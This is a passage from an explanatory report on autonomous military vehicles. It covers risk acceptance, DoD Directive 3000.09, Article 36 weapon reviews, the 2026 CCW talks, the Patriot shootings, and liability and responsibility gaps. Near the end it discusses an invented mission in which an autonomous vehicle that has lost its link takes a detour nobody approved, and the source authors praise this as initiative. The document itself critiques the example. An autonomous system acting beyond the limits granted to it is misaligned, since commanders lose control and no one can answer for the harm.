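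The official responsible for the supply vehicle therefore temporarily accepts the risk of the night runs, for 90 days or 50 runs, whichever comes first. The limit on runs is needed because a unit in heavy fighting could make a year's worth of trips in a month. The acceptance covers three vehicles on one track, carrying only cargo. In the acceptance, the official also names the engineer who must finish the missing work and sets aside the money for it.

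Renewing the acceptance requires a new signature and evidence of progress, and a second renewal goes to a more senior official. Before each departure, the vehicle's software checks the date and the number of runs, and blocks an unsupervised run if the acceptance has expired. The software never stops a vehicle already on the track because of an expired acceptance, and soldiers can still drive the vehicle remotely.

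The acceptance might expire in the middle of a battle, so the unit starts preparing the renewal after the 40th run. The official can also extend the acceptance within an hour if the need is real. The unsupervised runs stop if nobody signs a renewal or extension.

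## Extra approvals for armed vehicles

An official has accepted the risk that the supply vehicle will hit somebody by accident. Suppose its unit now wants an armed robot to escort it and defend it from drones and raiding parties. The engineers can reuse most of their work on brakes, detectors and monitors. But the escort needs approvals that the supply vehicle did not need, because it will also be used to hurt people deliberately, and software may choose which ones.

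### Who drives and who selects the target

The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies an armed vehicle by whether a person or the machine selects its targets, regardless of which one drives. The four vehicles at Fort Knox drove themselves while people controlled their weapons. A soldier could also drive a robot remotely while its gun selects and shoots at drones by itself.

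Under American policy, a *semi-autonomous weapon system* attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to attack. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes *operator-supervised* weapons, whose operator can end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

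A specific group means something like one particular column of enemy tanks, not any tank of a given model. A soldier who tells the escort to attack the three trucks now crossing a bridge has selected the targets. If the soldier instead tells it to attack any truck that crosses tonight, the software selects them.

| Who drives | Who controls the weapon | American category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
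| Software | No weapon fitted | Outside the directive | No |
| Software | Software marks targets, and a soldier chooses which to attack | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A soldier, remotely | Software shoots at drones attacking the vehicle, and a soldier can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, under an exemption |
| Software | Software selects and shoots at people, and a soldier can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, twice |
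| Software | Software selects and shoots at people, and nobody can stop it in time | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

Every armed version in the table also needs system safety work, testing and a legal review.

The categories depend on how the weapon works, not on how carefully the operator decides. If the escort's screen shows one target and gives the soldier two seconds to respond, a soldier who presses "yes" has formally selected that target. The directive sets no minimum time for the decision.

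### Human judgment over force

Both categories of weapon must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. A commander can exercise judgment in advance by choosing the place, the duration and the targets. For example, the escort might have permission to shoot at drones within 300 metres of the supply vehicle during its 44-minute trip. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within such limits must break it off or get further input from the operator. If the enemy is jamming the link, the escort can't get that input, so it must break off the attack.

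This flexibility makes sense because nobody could approve each shot against 20 drones arriving within a few seconds, and a rule loose enough for that situation would be far too loose for shooting at people. But a contractor and a commander could easily disagree about what is appropriate, so a programme should write down which decisions a person makes, when, and with what information.

The controls must also show trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the weapon will perform by itself. Operators need clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

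### Testing an armed vehicle

The testing rules apply to both categories and to every way of buying a weapon, including urgent purchases and prototypes. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. After the first operational tests, they must check that later changes have not weakened any critical safety feature.

Even a small change can be dangerous. Suppose the escort has five operating states, including "driving", "armed" and "firing", with 20 possible switches between them. Adding a sixth state, "link lost", creates up to ten more, one of which might take the gun straight from "link lost" to "firing". Because of this danger, the directive may require new operational tests of the whole weapon when the permitted switches change.

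Developers also have to show that they can reprogram the software quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It assigns an under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It also relies on the operational test office for standards and follow-up testing. In 2025, Hegseth ordered that office to cut its staff by about half.

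The main failure to prevent is an *unintended engagement*, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. Programmes must reduce this risk to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. They do not have to minimise it, because that would mean never firing the weapon.

### Two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon that does not qualify for an exemption needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding.

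| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Controls, training and tactics have demonstrated it |
| Safety | The design limits failures, and the plan for use accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets | Safeguards are in place, and somebody monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
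| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the legal review |

*Fielding* means making a weapon available for operational use. Exercises and experiments don't count, so a trial like the one at Fort Knox would not need the second approval. The approval would be needed to send even a few prototypes to the front for real missions.

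A modified version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the original approval. The directive gives no threshold for "substantially". Retraining the escort's detector for snow might not require new reviews, but teaching it to recognise a new kind of target probably would. A working group of officials can advise programme staff who are unsure.

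The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

Outsiders know very little about how strict the reviews are. According to a 2019 congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through the process, which was then seven years old. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. Programmes may have avoided designs that needed a review, or the reviews may have taken place in secret.

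### The exemptions

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that attack only equipment, to defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that attack only equipment, to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment.

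The escort's anti-drone gun is exempt from both reviews while a soldier supervises it. On a night run without a link to the soldier, nobody can stop the gun, so it needs both reviews even though the gun and its software are the same. A jammer would be exempt even without supervision.

The exemptions depend on the intended use, so a gun that could also shoot at people may qualify if the programme intends to use it only against drones. Commanders may not use or modify it in any other way without specific approval, but a rule alone is weak protection when soldiers are under attack. An interlock that limits the gun to targets in the air would be much better.

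### The directive in December 2026

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The January 2023 revision is 24 pages long, up from 15. It added the working group and a flowchart, but Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered another update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. No new version seems to have been announced by early December, so the 2023 text appears to be still in force. A programme manager should confirm this before relying on its wording. They should also check who now submits weapons for review, because in July Hegseth ordered the creation of a new portfolio manager for unmanned systems, as Williams (2026) reported in *Under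 new management*, and the 2023 text doesn't mention that office.

The planned update has started an argument about definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for treating the software "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) as a weapon system in its own right. That would require a new definition of an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions need only an update.

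The proposal to cover the kill chain addresses a gap. Suppose software at headquarters picks 200 targets overnight and sends them to 20 armed robots, and a soldier at each robot approves ten. Each robot is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, yet the software has done most of the selecting. But a definition wide enough to cover that software might also cover maps and intelligence databases, and senior officials could not review all of those carefully. A narrower change seems more practical. The Pentagon could keep the categories but specify how much time and independent information an operator needs before an approval counts as selecting a target.

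The speed of the update is also controversial. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) raised the risks of shorter testing and less human judgment, and asked how the department would reduce them. Congress was considering its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a fairly detailed Senate bill with uncertain prospects, and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon.

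### One fault in many weapons

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) argues that a mistake in an autonomous weapon can do unusual damage, which would make slow reviews easier to justify. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 American directive, according to the introduction to Scharre's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023).

The argument begins with the damage one weapon could do before somebody corrects it, which depends on what the weapon carries, how fast and how far it can attack, and how long a person takes to notice and intervene. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours and attack any radar it finds. If both mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have much more time and space to find a wrong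 target. A reusable drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles.

The next step is to count all the weapons that share the fault. If the escort can attack once a minute and nobody can stop it for ten minutes, it could make ten wrong attacks. Twenty escorts with the same software could make 200. People also make mistakes, but Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same one.

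Independent errors and a shared fault can have the same average failure rate but very different worst cases. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each control a robot, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of approving a wrong target on a given night. If their errors are independent, they will make about ten wrong attacks a night and hardly ever more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 autonomous robots share a fault that makes each of them attack a wrong target, and the conditions that trigger it in all of them occur on one night in 100. The average is still ten wrong attacks a night, but all 1,000 happen on the same night.

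### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre uses both cases to show how accidents happen in complicated weapons.

On 24 March a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which attacks radars. The system that identifies friendly aircraft also failed, as it had in many exercises. The battery needed a person's approval to fire, but the operator accepted the classification and approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew.

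The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, probably because of electromagnetic interference, a battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist. The operator switched the battery to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so this amounted to an order to fire, which the operator either did not know or had forgotten. The Patriot missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. When Scharre wrote, investigators still did not know why it had homed in on that aircraft.

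These were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign, and Army investigators called that 18 per cent rate unacceptable. But 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries may have had millions of chances to shoot at a friendly aircraft. Even a very low error rate per encounter can kill people when there are enough encounters.

A person approved the first shooting, so it is also good evidence against requiring human approval. Human control does not always prevent wrong attacks, and Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. If so, an army that insisted on human approval could kill more of its own soldiers over a whole war.

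The Patriot case also weakens the assumption that human errors are independent. An Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". If all 1,000 soldiers in the example approve whatever the software marks, they will make the same mistake on the same night, as the autonomous robots would.

Neither Patriot shooting was the kind of mass failure Scharre fears, so the two cases are evidence of how such weapons fail, but not of how likely a mass failure is. Human approval still has an advantage after the first wrong attack, because people can refuse the next one. The escort's engineers can get some of this protection by requiring a person to give new permission after every three attacks, which would limit the 20 faulty escorts to 60 wrong attacks instead of 200. Before giving permission, the soldier should look at the original video, without the software's labels.

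### The legal weapon review

A *weapon review* is a state's legal check that a new weapon can be used in accordance with international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires every state that has joined the protocol to do one when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare. A state that buys the escort abroad must therefore do its own review, although it can use the manufacturer's test results. Britain, Russia and Ukraine belong to the protocol. The United States does not, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

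The reviewers have to determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon "in some or all circumstances". They ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering or severe environmental damage, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. For a weapon that selects its own targets, they also need to know how well it distinguishes soldiers from civilians and whether it recognises people who are wounded or surrendering. Even after a favourable review, commanders must judge whether each attack is lawful in the circumstances. Article 36 does not set a review procedure or require states to publish the results.

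Whether a weapon passes review can depend heavily on where it will be used. Suppose the escort vehicle's software correctly flags 95 per cent of enemy soldiers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilians. Near a trench where 99 per cent of people are enemy soldiers, only about one in 9,400 of the people it flags would be a civilian. In a village where 1 per cent are enemy soldiers, more than half would be civilians. A review should therefore approve the weapon only within stated operating limits, and moving it from the trench to the village should lead to a new review.

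This process is difficult to apply to software that changes. A rifle will behave much the same for years after its review, but the escort's detector could start mistaking stretchers for mortar tubes after one retraining. Article 36 does not specify when a changed weapon becomes a new one. Lawyers may take months to review each update to software that developers can retrain in a day, but if they review only the first version, the army will soon be using software that no lawyer has assessed.

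A reasonable compromise is to attach conditions to the approval. The lawyers list the permitted targets and surroundings and the minimum test results for each. Developers may then make updates that meet these conditions without another review, but the lawyers must review the weapon again if an update adds a new type of target or setting, or if a test result falls below the minimum. This works only if the tests cover old abilities as well as new ones. It does not work for software that keeps learning in the field, because there is no fixed version to test or review.

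### The Geneva conference

Many governments think existing law and national reviews are not enough. They have tried to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which already has separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. Members instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding, as Jurist, a legal news service, reported.

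A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker during the final night. At about 2:00 a draft still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 they were gone. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

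Russia argued that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it had called for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty bans. Supporters of a treaty, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, replied that the people who wrote the existing laws did not have automated targeting in mind.

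The campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Some may therefore have made no firm commitment.

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Løvold, who clearly favours a treaty, thinks its supporters will now have to pursue one outside the CCW. That could produce clear rules sooner, but they would not bind Russia or the United States unless those states joined the treaty.

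## Assigning responsibility when an autonomous vehicle causes harm

Governments agreed in Geneva to work on an instrument that, according to Løvold, has "no clear content". For now, existing law has to determine who is responsible when an autonomous vehicle harms someone. The unarmed supply vehicle is the simpler case, because nobody intended it to hurt anyone.

### A death on a night run

Suppose the supply vehicle is on its 31st unsupervised run, and enemy jamming makes the satellite signal come and go. The operating limits require the vehicle to head for a waiting point once it has driven a kilometre without reliable positioning. But a recent software update contains an error that resets the distance count whenever the signal returns, even for a second. The vehicle drives on for 3 km as its position estimate gets worse, takes the farm road at a fork, and enters the village at 15 km/h.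 A villager who has broken curfew to fetch water steps out from behind a wall 4 metres ahead. The monitor brakes at once, but the vehicle needs 6.4 metres to stop, and it kills her. At 5 km/h, the limit for the stretch nearest the village, it would have stopped in 1.2 metres.

The engineers had tested the update by switching the satellite signal off and by shifting the position 30 metres, but not with a signal that cut in and out.

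| Who | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier who sent the vehicle off | The vehicle met every limit at departure; the link failed after 2 km | Cancelled the run before it began |
| Commander | Jamming had been heavy for three nights; the alternative was soldiers on foot | Waited, or sent the supplies another way |
| Risk acceptance authority | The estimate of one serious injury in 100,000 trips; a summary that called the update minor | Refused to accept the new version without more tests |
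| Developer | How the count worked; one simulation log in which it restarted too early | Fixed the error or warned the unit |
| Defence ministry, for the state | Updates were arriving faster than testers could check them | Hired more testers or slowed the updates |

The soldier was closest to the event but could do almost nothing once the vehicle had left. The commander made a defensible choice, because the operating limits allowed for jamming. According to Spayne and colleagues, a commanding officer in the Royal Navy is accountable for any urgent, deliberate breach of the safety rules, however great the risk to life. That principle doesn't help much here, because the software broke the limits and no officer knew.

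The death is strong evidence that the risk estimate was wrong. At the estimated rate of one serious injury in 100,000 trips, the chance of one within 31 trips is about 1 in 3,200. If the true rate under heavy jamming were one in 100, the chance would be about 27 per cent. The official who accepted the risk might say that it included this death, but they should have to explain why they relied on the estimate.

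The developer's simulation log matters most. If an engineer read it and ignored the early restart, the engineer was negligent and the case is fairly easy. If nobody read it because it was 40,000 lines long, someone still decided that it did not need to be read. If there was no log, and a competent team would not have thought to test a flickering signal, then perhaps nobody did anything wrong.

"Responsible" can mean that someone must explain what happened, pay for it or accept punishment for it. Even if nobody deserves punishment, the villager's family can still be owed an explanation and money.

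### The argument that nobody is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the *responsibility gap* in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn. The argument has four steps.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine can usually do both.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither of them can fully predict or control it.
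4. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm it causes.

Matthias concluded that societies must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover them.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons, using the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender.

1. A just war requires that people can fairly hold somebody responsible for the deaths a weapon causes.
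2. The designers are not responsible if they warned that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if they could not have predicted its choice.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the weapon chose the target.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
5. So nobody is responsible, and using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them fully but are too young to bear full responsibility.

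Matthias's first premise is too strong. An engineer who blasts rock beside a busy road cannot predict where each stone will land, but is responsible if one goes through a windscreen. To be responsible, people only need to be able to foresee the kind of harm, and the supply vehicle's engineers had listed "vehicle leaves the cleared track" as a hazard. The third premise does not fit the vehicle. Its detector does not retrain itself in the field, and the fatal error was in an ordinary counter. Nobody can say in advance which person a fixed neural network will miss, but the developers can measure how often it misses people, and the unit can decide where to use it.

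### Three replies

One reply is that responsibility rests with the people who deploy the machine. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of an autonomous system, so there is always a chain of responsibility too. They are right that people cannot escape responsibility by blaming the software. But a chain of decisions shows only that people contributed to a death, and in the version of the mishap without a log, all of them may have acted reasonably.

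Others say that people can share the responsibility. In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility*, Marcus Schulzke (2013) divides it among developers, commanders and political leaders according to what each contributed. This approach fits the village example well because each party controlled something different. However, each party could blame the others. The approach also works badly when someone dies because of several small decisions that were each reasonable.

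A third reply is to assign responsibility in advance. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) suggests that a person of high standing could agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would give that person a strong reason to ask hard questions before agreeing. It could also settle who has to explain what happened, resign or arrange compensation. But it is a poor basis for punishment, because agreeing to answer for a weapon does not make someone guilty of a killing they neither intended nor could have prevented.

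Assigning responsibility in advance is still the most useful of the three in practice, because software can now give approvals that people used to give. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that a colleague who approves a change can be questioned and disciplined, while a software agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has arranged for someone to be. Dykstra is writing about agents that change computer systems, but the same problem arises if the supply vehicle's software approves the vehicle's departure.

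### Unarmed and armed vehicles

The argument for a gap is weak for the supply vehicle and stronger for an armed escort that selects its own targets.

| Premise | Supply vehicle | Armed escort |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can predict or control the machine | Mostly fails, because people set the route, speed and software | Partly holds, because software picks each target |
| Somebody must be responsible for each death | Fails if it means blame, because some accidents have no culprit | Holds, because the army uses the weapon to kill on purpose |
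| The designers are not responsible | Fails if they ignored a known fault | Fails in the same case, but may hold if they disclosed the weapon's limits |
| The commander is not responsible | Fails if they knowingly broke the limits | Holds better the more freedom they gave the weapon |
| Nobody can punish the machine | Holds, but matters little | Holds, and matters if no person is to blame |

People accept that a well-maintained truck can kill someone when a part fails, and that the right response may be to pay the family and replace the part. They would find it much harder to accept that an army had shot a villager without anyone deciding to shoot her.

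The commander's responsibility depends largely on how much freedom the order gives the escort. If the order is to shoot drones within 300 metres for 44 minutes, the commander has made nearly all the important decisions and can answer for them. If the order is to shoot anyone carrying a weapon near the track, and the escort kills a farmer carrying a rake, the commander can answer for giving the order but not for the escort mistaking the rake for a rifle. Sparrow's argument is strongest in the second case, and it is a good reason not to give such orders.

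An unarmed machine can also decide who dies. Spayne and colleagues imagine a ship's AI that seals a burning compartment with engineers inside, killing them to save the ship. The unit avoided giving its supply vehicle such a choice by forbidding it ever to push through anything.

### The moral crumple zone

People are often quick to blame whoever was closest to an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by crumpling in a crash. A *moral crumple zone* protects the technology and its makers at the expense of a human operator who had little control. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the surprised pilots had to take over.

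The best-known case on the road is the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its operator looked at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak risk assessment and supervision of operators. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. That software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

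The legal consequences were uneven. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The operator bore some of the responsibility, because watching the road was the job. However, Uber's managers had designed a system that depended on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving, and they had more time and information with which to prevent the death.

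The supply vehicle's unit could create the same problem in step 2, when a soldier supervises the vehicle with a stop button. The vehicle's safety case allows for the soldier missing one person in 20. If the army punished a soldier who watched properly and still missed someone, it would be punishing a failure that its engineers had predicted and accepted. A soldier who was playing a game on a phone is more to blame, but investigators should also ask how long the shift was and who knew that soldiers were getting bored.

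### What the state owes

International law is fairly clear that a state is responsible for its soldiers' conduct, even when they exceed their orders. The UN's International Law Commission included this rule in articles it adopted in 2001. A government bringing a claim for a villager harmed by an autonomous vehicle would not have to prove which soldier or engineer was at fault.

A claimant would have to show that the state operating the vehicle broke an obligation. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. An accident despite good precautions might not breach that duty, but sending a vehicle past a village with hastily tested software might, especially if the developer knew of a software error and the ministry had no process for finding out about it.

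The family's position is weaker in practice, because usually only another state can bring such a claim, and courts in one country generally cannot hear a suit against a foreign state over what its forces did in an armed conflict. If the village is in the army's own country, the family depends on that country's law.

### Intent, and what a commander must know

Killing the villager was almost certainly not a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and nobody was attacking her. National criminal or military law can still punish someone whose serious carelessness causes a death, so an engineer who hid a known fault could be prosecuted.

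Intent is harder to judge with the armed escort. A commander who sends it into a crowded market, knowing that it will kill civilians in the ordinary course of events, can meet the Rome Statute's test. A commander who knows only that it might kill them probably does not. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for some crimes against civilians, so the answer may depend on the court. Mistakes by autonomous weapons will often fall between the two commanders' cases, because developers express the danger as a small probability.

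*Command responsibility* can make commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable only if they had effective control of the forces, knew or "should have known" about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Under Additional Protocol I, the knowledge test is instead whether superiors had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach.

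Command responsibility fits autonomous weapons badly because it depends on a subordinate's crime. Software cannot form criminal intent, so there may be no crime for the commander to prevent, as Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015). But if a commander learns that an autonomous escort vehicle shoots farmers and sends it out again, a prosecutor may not need the doctrine, because the commander made that decision knowing what would probably happen. Incident reports therefore matter legally as well as for safety, and an army should not let commanders protect themselves by not reading them.

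### Claims against the US government

If the unit were American and the village abroad, the family could not sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, the main law covering claims for harm caused by federal employees. That law excludes claims that arise in foreign countries. The family would probably have to use the Foreign Claims Act, in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which lets military claims commissions pay up to $100,000 for a death. If a larger claim is justified, the service can refer it to the Treasury to pay the rest.

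The family of someone killed may not need to prove that anyone was careless. The Army's rule, *Claims payable under the Foreign Claims Act* (eCFR), covers harm from "noncombat activity" as well as from negligent or wrongful acts. This is sensible when no one person deserves blame for the death.

But the family must file the claim within two years, and the claim must not arise from enemy action or result, even indirectly, from American forces' acts in combat. An official could refuse it because the enemy's jamming helped to cause this death or because the vehicle was carrying ammunition to the front. In 1968 Congress made an exception for accidents and malfunctions involving military aircraft on their way to or from combat missions. The exception doesn't cover ground vehicles, so a family might be paid if a cargo drone crashed into their house but not if an uncrewed truck drove into it.

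If the vehicle had killed an American soldier instead, there would be a different problem. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled that service members cannot sue the government for injuries "incident to service". The doctrine affects about 1.33 million people on active duty and 770,000 in the National Guard and reserves, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Feres Doctrine* (2026).

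In November 2025 the Supreme Court left the Feres rule in place by declining to hear a case that closely resembles an accident with a self-driving van. In 2021 Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck was off duty and riding a motorcycle home for lunch from an air force base in Missouri when a civilian government employee, distracted by a phone, turned a government van in front of him and killed him. The lower courts dismissed his widow's suit under Feres. In *Beck v. United States*, Justice Sotomayor (2025) agreed that Feres was hard to justify but thought Congress should change it. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that riding home for lunch was not incident to military service.

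The Supreme Court's last full decision on the Feres doctrine gave three reasons for it: the relationship between soldiers and the government is a federal matter, soldiers' families already receive benefits, and lawsuits could harm discipline by drawing judges into military decisions. The last reason applies much more strongly to a vehicle on a front-line track, where a court might have to consider whether the run was worth the danger, than to a van on an American base.

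The driver who hit Beck pleaded guilty and accepted full blame. If software had been driving, there would have been no driver to do so, and the family might have been able to sue only the software supplier.

### Claims against the contractor

Contractors have some protection when they build what the government ordered. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the military's contract required it to open outwards. The Supreme Court held that federal law can override a state-law claim over a design defect when the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the equipment's dangers.

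In the case of the village death, the supply vehicle's developer would probably fail this test. The contract required the vehicle to seek a waiting point after a kilometre without reliable positioning, and the software did not do that. The result could be different if the army had ordered the distance count to restart whenever the signal returned, and the developer had warned that this was dangerous.

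The detector is a harder case because the army can specify its results but not the contents of its neural network. *Boyle* gives the example of a government order for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The maker must still build it with the care that state law requires. By the same reasoning, specifying only a miss rate would probably not protect a developer who trained the detector badly.

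In April 2026, the Supreme Court limited contractors' protection from lawsuits over harm in war zones in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016, a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of the American company Fluor built a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. He killed five people and wounded 17, including Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. The Army had vetted and approved the man, but its investigation found Fluor primarily responsible because it had supervised him poorly. A lower court threw out Hencely's suit, ruling that the harm arose from combat activities under military command.

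The justices reversed that ruling six to three. They held that a combat setting does not protect a contractor from a state-law claim over conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised. Their decision let the case continue but did not find Fluor liable. The decision matters for the supply vehicle because the unit's contract forbids automatic updates, so a developer who sent one could not easily claim to have acted on the army's behalf.

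Justice Alito, dissenting, warned that such trials would force state courts to judge military decisions. That could happen in the village case, because the developer would surely argue that the commander should not have sent the vehicle out during heavy jamming. But giving contractors blanket protection would remove a good reason for them to fix faults, and soldiers already cannot sue the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could still pass a law to restore wider protection or to narrow the protection further.

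### Meaningful human control and meaningful human command

Lawyers and engineers can also prevent some disputes about responsibility by deciding beforehand what a commander has to do. The usual demand is for *meaningful human control*. Definitions differ, but Hepworth and colleagues find four common elements: trained and informed operators, a way to intervene in time, a predictable and reliable machine, and a system of accountability. The night runs lack the second element because nobody can intervene while the enemy is jamming the link.

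They propose *meaningful human command* instead, in which the commander sets the purpose and limits and the machine works within them. They argue that this fits how armies already assign responsibility, and that a system needing constant supervision gives the enemy a reason to attack its link to the supervisor.

| | Control asks the commander to | Command asks the commander to |
|---|---|---|
| Before departure | Provide a trained supervisor who understands the vehicle | Understand what the vehicle can do, and set its purpose and limits |
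| During the run | Make sure somebody can intervene in time | Answer its requests when there is a link |
| If the link fails | Have the vehicle stop, or not send it without a reliable link | Rely on the limits already set |
| After an accident | Explain why nobody stopped it | Explain why the orders were reasonable |

They illustrate the idea with an invented mission in which an autonomous ground vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report, with a recommendation, if a detour would lengthen the trip by more than 5 per cent. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without approval. When the message finally arrives, the vehicle is already partway round, and the commander approves.

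Hepworth and colleagues treat the vehicle's detour as a success, like a good subordinate's use of initiative. But it is the weakest part of their proposal when it comes to responsibility. If the vehicle had killed somebody before the message arrived, it would have done so on a route that nobody had approved. Unlike a human subordinate who exceeds an order, a vehicle cannot explain the choice or accept the consequences. The commander might also approve a detour that went well and disown the same detour if it killed someone.

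The commander could avoid this by setting a second limit for lost communications, because losing the link should never give a vehicle more freedom than somebody has already granted. The order might allow a detour of up to 5 per cent without asking, and up to 10 per cent if the link is down. If a longer detour were needed, the vehicle would have to wait. The 7 per cent detour would then be the commander's decision, whatever happened on it.

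The evidence for the proposal is thin. An assessment from 2020 rated several principles of this style of command as only partly applicable to machines. Hepworth and colleagues now consider all of them except mutual trust applicable, some with qualifications. They base this mainly on their own fictional mission, in which the technology works.

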